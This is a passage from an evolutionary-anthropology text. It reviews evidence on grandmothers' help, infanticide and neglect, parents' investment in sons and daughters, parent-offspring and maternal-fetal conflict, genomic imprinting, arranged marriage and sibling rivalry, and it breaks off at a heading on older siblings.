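Grandmothers' help explains why selection might favour living on after menopause more easily than it explains menopause itself. A woman is twice as closely related to her own child as to her daughter's, so forgoing another child to help would increase her inclusive fitness only if it led to more than two extra grandchildren. After menopause, helping no longer means forgoing a child, so even a little help is worth giving. *Grandparental co-residence and grandchild survival* makes the same distinction, noting that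 help to descendants may account for the length of life after menopause even if it isn't the only reason fertility ends.

Mirkka Lahdenperä and her colleagues used parish records to study whole lifetimes in Finnish and Canadian families before industrialisation. The review *Grandmothers matter* reports that women who lived longer after their last births had more grandchildren. However, healthy or prosperous families might have had both long-lived women and many children even if the grandmothers did nothing to help.

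A later Canadian study reduced this problem by comparing sisters. The study, described in Science News Explores' *Grandmother can be good for grandkids*, covered 3,382 maternal grandmothers and 56,767 grandchildren in the St Lawrence Valley between 1608 and 1799. In families where a woman died after her elder daughter had begun having children but before her younger daughter had, the elder daughters had more children than their younger sisters. Sisters share a family background, so this is better evidence that the grandmother's presence mattered, though elder and younger sisters can differ in other ways.

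A grandmother's effect on children's survival depends on which side of the family she is from. In 2008 Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed studies of how relatives affect child survival in populations with high birth and death rates, and found that the mother's mother was generally more beneficial than other kin. But many studies have found no effect of grandmothers, and the father's mother is more often associated with worse outcomes than with better ones. In some matrilineal societies, children are more likely to die if their mother's mother is alive, perhaps because the family has to divide its land or food among more people.

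The effect also has limits within a single population. *Kids benefit from grandmother involvement, until a certain point* reports on Finnish children born between 1731 and 1890. Survival among children aged two to five was almost 30 per cent higher if their maternal grandmother was alive. But grandmothers' help faded as they aged, and one of the researchers suspected that small children got less care when their parents faced greater demands. Caring for a frail grandmother may be one of those demands.

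All these benefits depend on a child having a grandmother who is alive, nearby and free to help. In *Demography of grandmothering*, Page, Dyble and colleagues (2025) studied how often this is true among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. They watched 78 children under six for about nine hours each and recorded every 20 seconds who was looking after them.

| | Mother's mother | Father's mother |
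|---|---|---|
| Alive | 55% | 44% |
| Living in the same camp | 32% | 14% |
| Seen giving any care | 28% | 10% |
| Share of all care given to children under two | 3% | 0.3% |

The average Agta woman has her last baby at about 41 and has dependent children until she is 52. By 59 she is likely to be ill or dead, which leaves only seven years in which she is fit and has no young children of her own. Grandmothers aged 52 to 59 had about six grandchildren under 11, twice as many as younger grandmothers, and gave each one about half as much care, so their total care was roughly the same. These averages come from only 23 women, but in Page and colleagues' statistical models, having more children and grandchildren was also associated with less care for each grandchild.

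The Agta aren't unusual in this. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found that among two groups of South American foragers, the Ache and the Hiwi, only about 10 per cent of women in their thirties lived with their mothers. If ancestral families were like these, most young mothers would have had to rely on other helpers, and selection for long-lived grandmothers would have been weaker than the Hadza evidence suggests. But Page and colleagues measured only childcare, and food is a large part of what Hadza grandmothers provide. The Agta grandmothers who did help also tended to take on demanding tasks, such as feeding and washing the child.

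## Whether parents invest according to a child's prospects

Parents are equally related to all the children they have together, so relatedness can't explain why they give one child more than another. That leaves the other two terms of Hamilton's rule: how much a parent's care improves a child's chances of having descendants, and how much it takes from the parent's other children, including any not yet born. Daly and Wilson's hypothesis of discriminative parental solicitude predicts that parental feeling varies with both. The starkest evidence comes from parents who kill their newborns.

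### Why parents kill newborns

In 1984 Daly and Wilson read ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies and found infanticide in 39 of them. The accounts of 35 societies also gave the circumstances in which people did it. Laughlin (1994), in *Pre- and Perinatal Anthropology III*, lists the most common circumstances.

| Circumstance | Societies (of 35) |
|---|---|
| The baby is deformed or ill | 21 |
| The mother conceived it in adultery | 15 |
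| The baby is a twin | 14 |
| The mother is unmarried | 14 |
| It came too soon after a sibling, or the family has too many children | 11 |

Nearly all of these cases of infanticide involve a baby with poor prospects, a mother without the means to raise it, or a husband who isn't the father. A baby conceived in adultery is just as closely related to its mother, but she may lose her husband's support. Among the Yanomamö, the woman usually decides, and her husband seems to influence the decision only when he seriously doubts that the child is his.

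Other surveys suggest that a newborn's effect on existing children matters a good deal. Gary Granzberg found that 18 of 70 societies killed a twin, and that in 16 of those 18 a mother would have had great difficulty raising two babies at once. John Whiting and his colleagues found that 36 per cent of the 72 societies whose motives they could establish killed babies born too soon after a sibling. The practice was more common among people who lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. Quillette (2018) quotes one of the Ache of Paraguay, whose mother killed the next baby after being told, "You won't have enough milk for the older one."

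These surveys count the reasons people gave, not how often they acted on them. A society where parents killed one deformed baby in fifty would count the same as one where they killed every deformed baby. Daly and Wilson, in *Killing Children*, acknowledge that ethnographers seldom recorded numbers. Some of the reasons also fit the theory badly. Among the Bariba of Benin, an elder might beat a baby to death because it was born with teeth, which people took as a sign of witchcraft. *Attitudes to and incidence of infanticide* (Macfarlane, 2002) quotes an older survey by Edward Westermarck that lists bad luck and the mother's fear of losing her looks among the motives.

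### The mother's age and the help she can expect

Whether selection favours raising a baby depends on how the baby's prospects compare with the number of later children the mother would lose by raising it. Suppose a woman has no one to help her, and her newborn has a 30 per cent chance of growing up if she keeps it. Raising it would mean she successfully raises a tenth fewer children later. If she is 18 and could otherwise expect to raise four more, she loses 0.4 of a child to gain 0.3, so selection favours giving the baby up. If she is 38 and could otherwise expect to raise only half a child more, she loses 0.05 to gain 0.3, so selection favours keeping it. Her relatedness to each of these children is 1/2, so it cancels out of the comparison.

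Young mothers should therefore be more likely than older ones to kill a newborn, and they are. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy collected birth histories from the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, one of the few peoples for whom infanticides have been counted, and found that women killed a much smaller share of their newborns as they grew older. Daly and Wilson found higher rates among young mothers in Canada too. Unmarried Canadian women had about 12 per cent of the babies born between 1977 and 1983 but committed more than half of the infanticides by mothers, at least seven times the rate of married women. But young mothers are also more often poor, frightened and desperate to hide a pregnancy. Fear of the police or of disapproving employers can't explain the Ayoreo pattern, because Ayoreo women had neither to fear, but young Ayoreo women were also less likely to have a settled husband.

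In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy (2001) argues that women evolved to become attached to a baby more readily in some circumstances than in others. She rejects both the idea that women automatically love every baby they bear and the reply that maternal love is a social invention. She lists the mother's youth, closely spaced births and lack of support as the main risk factors for infanticide.

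Mothers in other ape species seldom show this kind of caution. Hrdy notes that in many thousands of hours of observation, nobody had reported a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injuring her own infant. Monkey and ape mothers also seldom abandon their young, except among marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys whose mothers depend on others to carry the babies. Natural History's *Mothers and Others* reports that mothers in a captive colony of cotton-top tamarins abandoned their infants 12 per cent of the time when older offspring were there to help, and 57 per cent of the time when they weren't.

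Women depend on help for a similar reason. A chimpanzee mother raises one infant until it can feed itself and then has another, whereas a woman usually has a new baby while her older children still need feeding. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* attributes what Hrdy called "ambivalent mothering" to this overlap. If so, a woman's commitment to her baby should depend on whether she expects a partner, mother or sister to help, just as tamarin mothers' commitment apparently depends on the help they can expect. The comparison rests on few species, though, and captive animals may abandon young for reasons that wouldn't arise in the wild.

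### How infanticide can fit the theory

Selection does not favour raising every baby, which helps explain why infanticide occurs. According to CARTA's *Maternal Infanticide*, the act could be adaptive when the infant has little chance of surviving or reproducing and giving it up lets the mother have more children later or do more for those she already has. Kin selection can therefore favour a mother who abandons one baby but would risk her life for another.

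The timing of infanticide fits as well. *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide* (Brewis) reports that where custom permits infanticide, it almost always happens within a day or two of birth, before the mother has invested much in the child. She has usually had little time to become attached to it. Among the Mardudjara of Australia, people smothered the baby in sand before the mother could see its face or hear it cry. This precaution would be pointless if these mothers were indifferent to babies. A 1999 Salon article about Hrdy's book *Mother Nature* reports that many women who killed a newborn later became devoted mothers.

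As far as anyone has counted, the evidence mostly fits the theory. It would have counted against the theory if parents had killed healthy, well-spaced babies as readily as sick ones, if women near the end of their childbearing years had killed babies more often than girls with twenty fertile years ahead, or if mothers with plenty of help had done so more often than those with none. So would evidence that families short of food regularly sacrificed a healthy five-year-old, who had already survived the most dangerous years, to save a newborn. The killing of healthy girls is the main evidence that doesn't fit. Salon describes a village in Papua New Guinea where parents killed 41 per cent of the babies born between 1974 and 1978, and 15 of the 20 victims were girls.

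Researchers can also stretch the theory to cover too many cases. Hrgović (2025), in *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, places miscarriage, neglect and infanticide on a single scale of adaptive responses to hardship. But babies die more often in poor districts even when their parents do everything they can, so a link between poverty and infant deaths doesn't show that parents have withheld care. Hrgović also cites a British finding that mental illness is more common among mothers who kill a child over six months old than among those who kill a younger one. A mother who kills a thriving two-year-old during a psychosis is not following a strategy that raised anyone's fitness.

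### Neglect in north-east Brazil

Neglect is harder to establish than killing, because a sick child may die however hard its parents try to save it. The best-known account comes from Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who first lived in the shantytown of Alto do Cruzeiro in 1964. *Death without Weeping* describes mothers who nursed the babies they considered "keepers" but held back from those who seemed to want to die. She came to call this "mortal neglect". *Mother love* (Scheper-Hughes, 1994) explains that women who expected to lose many babies delayed becoming attached and thought of some infants as temporary visitors. She says she isn't claiming these women lacked mother love.

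Her observations are close to what Daly and Wilson would predict, since the mothers favoured the babies most likely to live. But a woman might also decide that a baby was doomed only after it had died. If her child has died of diarrhoea, she may find it easier to believe that it never wanted to live than that a clinic could have saved it.

Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun disputed the account in 1988, using fieldwork from a similar community in the same period. They argued that mothers tried hard to get treatment, despite great obstacles, and that a mother who didn't cry at a funeral might be following her religion. People said that a mother's tears would wet her dead child's wings and keep it from flying to heaven. *Cumbered Cries* (2015) continues the argument with 316 interviews about child deaths in the state of Ceará, including 58 accounts by grieving mothers. Those accounts are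 good evidence that poor women mourn their children, but mothers who neglected a child would be less likely to tell an interviewer about it. Brewis, writing before *Cumbered Cries* was published, thought that neither side had systematically observed how mothers treated sick babies.

If the critics are right, these women kept spending scarce money and time on babies with poor chances. That would be evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which parents readily give up on such babies, but it would fit a weaker version in which they give up only when nothing seems likely to help.

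*No More Angel-Babies on the Alto* (Scheper-Hughes, 2013) describes how infant deaths later became uncommon there. Women had fewer babies, expected each to live, and no longer waited to see which ones would. Because these changes happened among the same families, they suggest that mothers had been responding to the danger rather than following a fixed custom. But better water and health care arrived together with contraception and changes in the Church, so it's hard to say which changed the mothers' behaviour.

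### Care for sick and premature children

Most parents of a frail baby never consider abandoning it, but they may still give it less attention than a healthier sibling. Janet Mann observed seven mothers in the United States with their premature twins and recorded how much they held, kissed, soothed and talked to each baby. At four months, about half the mothers gave more of this care to the healthier twin, and the rest showed no preference. At eight months, all seven favoured the healthier twin.

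Comparing twins with each other rules out differences in the mothers' age, income and temperament. But the study covered only seven families, and a healthier baby smiles and babbles more, which makes it more rewarding to play with. On the proxy view, the preference may work through that reward, because selection gave mothers a delight in lively babies, who were the most likely to survive. Mann's measure also didn't cover everything a mother does. A mother might play more with the stronger twin but spend more nights at the hospital with the weaker one.

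Whether Hamilton's rule favours the healthier child can depend on how much care a parent has to give. Suppose a healthy child has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without extra care, and one unit of care raises this to 95 per cent. A sick child has a 5 per cent chance, which one unit raises to 15 per cent and five units to 80 per cent. A mother who can spare only one unit does best by giving it to the healthy child, but if she can spare six, she should give one to the healthy child and five to the sick one.

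David Beaulieu and Daphne Bugental tested a prediction of this kind in 2008. Mothers with few resources invested less in infants at high medical risk, such as those born early, than in infants at low risk. Mothers with more resources invested more in the high-risk infants. The finding shows how the same theory can predict neglect in one family and devotion to a disabled child in another. This reversal is better evidence for the theory than a simple preference for healthy children would be, because few rival explanations predict it. Exhaustion might also explain it, since a mother who is already struggling may not manage a baby that cries all night, while one who is coping responds to the baby's greater need.

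An earlier trial by Bugental's team comes closer to showing cause. They randomly assigned mothers at risk of abusing their children to home visits that taught them to work out why caring for the baby was difficult and what to do about it, to ordinary home visits, or to no visits. In the first year, 4 per cent of the first group physically abused their child, compared with 23 per cent of mothers given ordinary visits and 26 per cent of those given none. Families with a medically fragile child benefited most. Apparently a mother's treatment of such a child depends partly on whether she thinks she can cope, and this can change within months.

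### Sons, daughters and parents' condition

The killing of healthy girls raises the question of when sons have better prospects than daughters, and when daughters do. In 1973 Robert Trivers and Dan Willard proposed an answer for mammals, which researchers have since applied to human families. *Socioeconomic status and sex ratio in the contemporary Hungarian population* sets out its three assumptions: mothers in good condition raise offspring in good condition, the difference lasts into adulthood, and it affects males' reproduction more than females'. A strong stag may father dozens of calves and a weak one none, while most hinds have a few. In humans, "condition" usually means wealth or social status.

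Suppose that half of all children grow up in good condition and half in poor condition, and that they can expect to have the following numbers of children.

| Condition as an adult | Son's expected children | Daughter's expected children |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 3 |
| Poor | 1 | 2 |

Sons and daughters have the same average number of children, 2.5, because there are equal numbers of men and women and every child has one father and one mother. But prosperous parents can expect one more grandchild from a son than from a daughter, and poor parents can expect one more from a daughter than from a son. Selection would then favour any mechanism that led prosperous parents to have more sons and poor parents more daughters.

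Even if poor parents should have more daughters than sons, it doesn't follow that they should invest more in the daughters they already have, though many researchers have assumed it does. Suppose poor parents have one son and one daughter, and enough extra food to bring one of them into good condition. If the food would give the son three more expected children and the daughter only one more, they should feed the son. They should favor the daughter only if their help would do less for a son. For example, if a man must pay ten cattle for a wife, five cattle may be useless to him, while the same wealth spent on a daughter's health would help her somewhat. Carl Veller, David Haig and Martin Nowak showed in 2016 that the prediction about the sex of offspring holds under very general conditions, but that the prediction about investment in each son or daughter holds only under rather special ones.

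### The sex ratio at birth

People usually give birth to about 105 or 106 boys for every 100 girls, and the ratio is hard to shift, so studies of it are prone to false results. In 2007 Satoshi Kanazawa extended the Trivers-Willard idea to looks, arguing that beauty helps daughters more than sons. In a survey of about 3,000 Americans, he found that the most attractive parents had a girl first 56 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for everyone else.

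The statistician Andrew Gelman and his coauthor David Weakliem objected that real differences in the sex ratio are usually below one percentage point and that Kanazawa could have compared the attractiveness ratings in several other ways. They also counted the children of celebrities on *People* magazine's lists of the most beautiful people and found slightly fewer girls than usual.

A survey of this size is too small to settle the matter, as a rough calculation shows. When a researcher compares two groups of 1,500 births, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.8 percentage points, so a result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 3.6 points. If the true difference is half a point, that threshold is seven times the true figure, and about one in five significant results would have the wrong sign. The researcher would need more than 300,000 births to have an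 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

Studies of the very rich also give mixed results. *Revisiting a Sample of U.S. Billionaires* reports that men who inherited their fortunes had more sons than the American average, as the hypothesis predicts, but self-made men didn't, and heiresses had far fewer sons. Small samples tend to produce such patterns by chance, even if one could find a reason for each result.

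Martin Kolk and Sebastian Schnettler examined about three million Swedish births from 1960 to 2007 and found no link between the sex ratio and any of many measures of the parents' status. Their sample was large enough that comparing a richer and a poorer half would probably have revealed a difference of even 0.15 points. Parents' status therefore has little or no effect on the sex ratio at birth in Sweden. The study can't rule out an effect of severe hunger, because few Swedish mothers went hungry.

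Positive results often come from places where parents can choose a child's sex. Luo, Zhao and Weng (2016), in *Sex-Biased Parental Investment among Contemporary Chinese Peasants*, found that higher-status families in central south China had a larger share of sons. But *Socioeconomic status influences sex ratios in a Chinese rural population*, which tests the same prediction, points out that sex-selective abortion and different treatment of boys and girls can also change the ratio. Many couples in China wanted a son, and richer ones may simply have been better able to get one.

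### How parents treat sons and daughters

The strongest supporting cases concern how parents treat children after birth. The Mukogodo of Kenya gave up foraging for herding in the early twentieth century and became poorer than their neighbours. Their men had trouble paying for wives, while their women could marry into richer groups. In 1986 Lee Cronk counted 98 girls but only 66 boys under five, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce. Parents took daughters to the clinic more often and nursed them longer, so more boys may have died. Yet mothers generally told Cronk that they would rather have sons, so they were presumably not working out which sex would give them more grandchildren.

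Tamás Bereczkei and Robin Dunbar reported a similar bias among Hungarian Roma, who, unlike other Hungarians, breast-fed daughters longer than sons and kept them in school longer. Roma women who married into better-off families had healthier babies, and parents had more grandchildren through daughters than through sons. But eldest daughters also did much of the work of raising younger siblings, so parents would have reason to value them even if sons' prospects did not depend more on wealth.

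In some societies, high-ranking families showed the opposite bias. Mildred Dickemann argued that such families in northern India killed daughters because women there married upwards, which left the highest-ranking girls with few possible husbands while their brothers could choose among many brides. This fits the hypothesis, but fear of a dowry's cost or of the shame of an unmarried daughter would also have given families a reason to prefer sons. We can learn little from the excess of girls among the victims in the Papua New Guinea village unless we also know which families killed them.

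Boys and girls may also respond differently to the same treatment. van Bodegom, Rozing and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic status determines sex-dependent survival of human offspring*, found that a family's status affected the survival of sons and daughters differently in an African population. Infant boys are generally more fragile than girls, so poverty could kill more of them without any favouritism. Pink, Schaman and Fieder (2017), in *Sex Differences in Intergenerational Income Transmission and Educational Attainment*, found that sons in a long-running Wisconsin survey gained more income from their parents' income and education than daughters did. But employers paid women less and many mothers left work, so equal help from parents could likewise have produced unequal incomes. Luo and colleagues' finding that sons' lead in schooling was larger in higher-status families reflects more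 directly what parents provided.

Large American studies that measured parents' behaviour more directly found little evidence that parents favour sons or daughters according to their own status. In 1999, Jeremy Freese and Brian Powell examined a national survey of teenagers and found no consistent tendency for high-status parents to favour sons or low-status parents daughters. Two years later, Matthew Keller, Randolph Nesse and Sandra Hofferth found no such effect in another national sample. Lynch, Wasielewski and Cronk (2018), in *Sexual conflict and the Trivers-Willard hypothesis*, tried to make people in an online experiment feel richer or poorer and then measured whether they preferred sons or daughters. The clearest result was that women preferred daughters and men preferred sons, whatever their circumstances. Feeling poor for a few minutes is a weak substitute for growing up poor, but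 this limitation doesn't apply to the national surveys, which compared families who really were rich or poor.

These null results count against a fixed rule that makes rich parents everywhere favour sons. They don't refute the view that evolved motives track fitness, because an American father's wealth may do as much for a daughter's family as for a son's. Either parents respond to local conditions, such as the price of a wife, or the Mukogodo and Roma results have explanations specific to those groups.

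Among the Mosuo, whose men live with their sisters, a mother's help seems to depend on what it can achieve for each child. *Not leaving home* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2016) compared what happened to sons and daughters after their mother died. Sons became about 40 per cent more likely to move out, while daughters were no more likely to leave but had their first child later. Mothers therefore seem to help sons stay at home, where they are freer to find partners, and to help daughters start a family. However, the study did not observe the help itself, and a daughter who has lost her mother may also put off having children because she must run the household.

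A study in *Human Nature* in June 2026 also found that daughters and sons received different kinds of help, rather than one sex receiving more. *Parents invest differently in daughters and sons, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes how Sid Dougan, William Costello and David Buss analysed questionnaires from 105 American adults about 73 things their parents might have done for them. Daughters recalled more protection, material support and advice about relationships, while sons recalled more athletic training and encouragement to compete. The study didn't compare richer and poorer families, so it doesn't test Trivers and Willard's idea. Dougan was surprised that mothers as well as fathers encouraged competition more in sons than in daughters. He explained this by inclusive fitness, since a son's children are his mother's descendants too, but that reasoning was available before the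 study and hadn't led him to predict the result.

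## Conflict between parents and children and between siblings

The division of care that best serves a parent's inclusive fitness often differs from the one that best serves each child's. In 1974 Robert Trivers used Hamilton's rule to predict that family members would quarrel as well as love one another, and what they would quarrel about. These predictions don't follow from a general belief that families are affectionate.

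### When a mother should stop and her child should not

Suppose a mother is nursing a toddler, which delays her next pregnancy. Another month of nursing adds *B* to the toddler's fitness and takes *C* from the next child's. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection on the mother favours weaning once *C* exceeds *B*. The toddler's relatedness is 1 to itself but only 1/2 to a full sibling, so selection on the toddler favours more nursing until *C* exceeds 2*B*. If the next child has a different father, the toddler's relatedness to it is 1/4 and the limit is 4*B*.

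In the table, *B* and *C* are changes in a child's chance of growing up, in percentage points.

| Toddler's age | *B* | *C* | Who does better if nursing stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 2 | No one |
| 24 months | 2 | 2 | Mother |
| 36 months | 1 | 2 | Toddler, if the next child is a full sibling |
| 48 months | 0.5 | 2 | Toddler, if the next child is a half-sibling |

The theory predicts that mother and toddler will conflict over nursing only between 24 and 36 months if the next child is a full sibling, or between 24 and 48 months if it is a half-sibling. Before that period both do better if nursing continues, and after it both do better if nursing stops. By the same reasoning, parents should urge their children to be more generous to one another than the children are inclined to be. A mother gains if her son gives up food that is worth slightly more to his full sister than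 to him, but he gains only if it is worth more than twice as much to his sister.

The calculation shows where family members' interests differ, but not who gets their way or whether they quarrel openly. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, and placed more hope in newer models of how such conflicts end.

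### Conflict in pregnancy

The best evidence comes from before birth, when custom and upbringing can't affect how the child behaves. Haig (1993), in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, argued that selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients from the mother, and maternal genes that limit the supply. Early in pregnancy, fetal cells invade the lining of the womb and remodel its arteries so they can no longer constrict. The mother then can't reduce the nutrients in the blood reaching the placenta without depriving her own tissues, and the placenta can release hormones directly into her blood.

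Haig proposed that one of these hormones, human placental lactogen, makes the mother less responsive to insulin. On its own, this would keep her blood sugar high for longer after meals, but her body compensates by making more insulin. If she can't make enough, she develops gestational diabetes. If mother and fetus had identical interests, it would be odd for one hormone to raise her blood sugar and another to lower it. Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, adds that the placenta makes large quantities of growth-promoting hormones that have little effect because the mother's tissues have become insensitive to them.

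The evidence that conflict explains some complications of pregnancy is weaker. Haig interpreted pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure, as the result of a poorly nourished fetus increasing its blood supply. *Pre-eclampsia and maternal–fetal conflict* notes that the condition is common only in humans, whose placentas invade the womb most deeply. *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* reports that weaker embryos don't cause more nausea, which contradicts one conflict theory of pregnancy sickness. That theory held that the mother feels sick because an embryo close to being rejected sends very strong hormonal signals. According to the review, it is still plausible that fetuses evolved to produce more and more of a hormone called GDF15, and that nausea is a side effect.

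Furness suggests that the best time for birth also differs between mother and fetus. Among more than 3.5 million single births in the United States in 2022, the average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but deaths in the first month were rarest among babies of 3,500 to 3,700 grams. The average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, while deaths were rarest at 39 to 40 weeks. If mothers do best with slightly smaller and earlier babies, that would explain both gaps. But illness can make a baby both small and likely to die, and very early births pull down the average. The median pregnancy lasted 39 weeks, within the safest range.

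There is better evidence that the fetus has some influence on when it is born. Family studies attribute 11 to 35 per cent of the variation in the length of pregnancy to the fetus's genes and 13 to 23 per cent to the mother's. Women whose first baby came very early were a third less likely to have another very early birth if they changed partners, presumably because the second baby inherited genes from a different father.

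### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

People have two copies of most genes and use both. But for some genes (about 120 by one count and more than 300 by another), cells mainly use the copy from one parent. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. It seems wasteful, because a person who uses only one copy has no spare if that copy is faulty.

In *The tempo of human childhood*, Kotler and Haig (2018) explain it by applying Hamilton's rule to each copy separately. A gene that a child inherited from its mother has a 50% chance of being in any of her other children. A gene from its father has the same chance of being in a full sibling, but almost no chance of being in a half-sibling with a different father. If the next baby in the nursing example is a half-sibling, selection on the toddler's maternal copies favours nursing until 36 months, while selection on its paternal copies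 favours nursing for as long as it benefits the toddler. The difference disappears if couples mate for life.

Genes that promote growth in the womb should therefore tend to be active when inherited from the father, and genes that restrain it when inherited from the mother. Researchers broadly find this pattern. In one family with a faulty copy of the growth gene *IGF2*, children who inherited it from their father grew poorly in the womb, while those who inherited it from their mother grew normally. In one region of chromosome 11, too much activity from paternal copies causes Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome, in which the fetus grows too large, and too much activity from maternal copies causes Silver–Russell syndrome, in which it grows too little.

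About 40 per cent of babies with either syndrome are born early, which fits the theory less well, because overactive paternal genes might be expected to prolong pregnancy. Furness reasonably suggests that an overgrown fetus has to be born early to be born safely.

Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues (2023), in *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function of the imprinted Igf2 gene*, tested the effect on mothers directly in mice. They deleted the father's copy of *Igf2* from the hormone-producing cells of the placenta, and in comparison litters they deleted the mother's copy, which is normally inactive. Mothers whose litters lacked the father's copy didn't develop the usual insulin resistance of pregnancy. Their fetuses weighed 9 per cent less and had 33 per cent less sugar in their blood, although the placentas were a normal weight. The experiment shows that a gene the fetus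 inherits from its father changes the mother's metabolism in a way that feeds the fetus. It doesn't show that the change leaves her with fewer later offspring, which the conflict theory also requires.

The theory also implies that imprinting should evolve in other animals that develop a placenta. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, looked for it in *Poeciliopsis prolifica*, a small fish whose ancestors evolved a placenta separately from mammals. They crossed two inbred strains in both directions, to separate the effect of the parent's sex from the effect of the strain, and found 84 protein-coding genes with strong evidence of imprinting in the placenta. One of them, *grb10*, restrains growth in mammals, and in both mammals and this fish it is more active when inherited from the mother. An earlier study of a lizard with a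 placenta found no imprinting, but it examined the counterparts of genes imprinted in mammals and could have missed other imprinted genes.

Conflict may not explain every imprinted gene. In *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, Wolf and Hager (2006) argue that so many imprinted genes use the maternal copy because it sometimes benefits offspring by making them better suited to their mother's body. The fish have the same imbalance, with 55 maternal genes to 29 paternal ones, which the conflict theory doesn't obviously predict.

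This physiology is strong evidence that selection has acted on differences of interest within families. It is not evidence for or against the idea that people care about relatedness, because a placenta can respond to relatedness without having motives.

### Weaning and growing up

Frequent nursing suppresses ovulation, so a baby that sucks hard and wakes often at night delays the birth of a sibling who would compete for its mother's care. Kotler and Haig find signs of this conflict in two rare disorders of chromosome 15. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack working paternal copies of certain genes, suck weakly, show little interest in feeding and sleep too much. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the maternal copies, are unusually wakeful. Kotler and Haig conclude that the paternal genes normally promote suckling and waking, and they describe a new mother's exhaustion as an adaptation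 of genes her baby inherited from its father.

These disorders disrupt development in many ways, so a baby may suck weakly for reasons unrelated to weaning. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome suck weakly as babies but later become obsessed with food. Haig and others first linked this change to weaning from the breast, but Kotler and Haig now link it to a second weaning at about seven, when children move from specially prepared food to an adult diet. Because the explanation can be shifted by several years to fit the facts, it needs an independent test.

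Paternal genes also seem to delay puberty, since children who inherit a faulty copy of *MKRN3* or *DLK1* from their father tend to mature early. Kotler and Haig leave open whether late puberty used to help the child and harm its relatives, or the reverse. An unmarried daughter might use up food her family needed, or she might help feed her younger brothers. Girls whose fathers are absent, or who live with half-brothers or stepbrothers, tend to mature earlier, perhaps because helping younger half-siblings adds less to their inclusive fitness than helping full siblings would. But such girls often grow up under more strain, and they may have inherited early puberty from mothers who also started their families young.

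Quarrels between teenagers and parents are weaker evidence still. A girl who would rather see her friends than look after her brother behaves as Trivers would predict, but almost any theory of adolescence would predict the same. She may want independence, or misjudge a danger that her parents understand better. The evidence would be stronger if teenagers resisted helping younger half-siblings more than full siblings in otherwise similar families. Even then, researchers would have to rule out resentment of a stepparent.

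### Choosing a husband or wife

Parents and children can also disagree about marriage. Suppose a daughter's marriage into a rich family would help her brothers have 1.5 more children between them, but would leave her with one child fewer than if she married the man she prefers. Her parents would gain half a grandchild overall. To her, a full brother's child counts half as much as her own, so she would lose one child and gain the equivalent of 0.75.

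Surveys in several countries find, as expected, that children care more than their parents about a partner's looks. Parents care more about a shared religion and background, which helps build ties that benefit the whole family. Agey (2024), in *Arranged and non-arranged marriages have similar reproductive outcomes in Nepal*, cites a worldwide survey in which 85.4 per cent of ethnographies described disagreement over the choice of spouse. Such disputes are therefore widespread across societies, but the figure does not show how many families in each society have them.

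Agreement seems to be more common in Nepal. Agey examined 3,307 pairs of parents and unmarried children who had each chosen the two most important qualities in a spouse from a list of four: beauty, education, a well-paid job and love. Parents and sons chose the same two more than half the time, and parents and daughters about a third of the time, compared with a sixth of the time expected by chance. Fewer than one pair in ten had no choice in common.

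Agey also compared 1,298 married women and found that those in arranged marriages had as many children as those who had chosen their own husbands, after she adjusted for age, education and income. Their children were just as likely to survive. *Free mate choice does not influence reproductive success in humans* reports similar results from three other societies, though studies in Indonesia and China found differences in opposite directions.

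These results don't refute the theory, because parents also want grandchildren and would rarely choose a husband who would leave their daughter childless. A full test would also count her siblings' children, since they are the ones who should gain from her parents' choice. Arranged marriages may also bring help that makes up for a less attractive husband. For *Socioeconomic benefits and limited parent–offspring disagreement in arranged marriages in Nepal* (2023), Agey, Crippen and colleagues held 19 group discussions in a hill community west of Kathmandu. One young wife explained that a woman in an arranged marriage can ask her parents, "what kind of man did you get me?", whereas a woman who chooses her own husband can't complain to her family about him.

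### Full and half-siblings

Inclusive fitness theory predicts more help and less rivalry between full siblings than between half-siblings. Households with half-siblings usually differ from others in other ways too, so the most useful comparisons come from families where full and half-siblings grow up together. William Jankowiak and Monique Diderich studied such families in a polygynous Mormon community in the United States, where a man's children by several wives live close together and their religion teaches them to regard one another as one family. In 2000 they reported that people still tended to feel closer to their full siblings.

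This counts against the idea that living together and being told they are family is enough to make children equally close. It counts less against Holland's version of the nurture view, because each mother feeds and comforts her own children, who become close through her. Rivalry between wives could also divide their children. Half-siblings do help one another, as the stepchildren in historical Utah did when they looked after the younger children of the new marriage. The theory predicts that half-siblings, whose relatedness is 1/4, will still help one another, but less than full siblings do.

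### Rivalry over land

Inheritance gives even full siblings a reason to compete. Suppose that two brothers could each raise 2.5 children on half of their parents' farm, and that a brother without land would raise none. The parents would have more grandchildren by leaving the whole farm to one son if he could then raise more than 5 children. The landless son benefits only if his brother could raise more than 7.5, because each nephew or niece counts for half as much to him as his own child. If the heir could raise between 5 and 7.5, the landless son's interests conflict with his parents'. If the two are half-brothers, the landless son should object unless the heir could raise more than 12.5.

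A brother can reduce sibling rivalry by giving up his claim to parental resources. Zhou and colleagues found that men in Tibetan populations who became monks eased this competition among their siblings. Several historical studies suggest that siblings of the same sex tend to harm each other's prospects while those of the opposite sex tend to help, as expected where brothers compete for the same land. But parents who divide property by custom would produce much the same pattern, even if the brothers were devoted to each other.

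### Older siblings and survival

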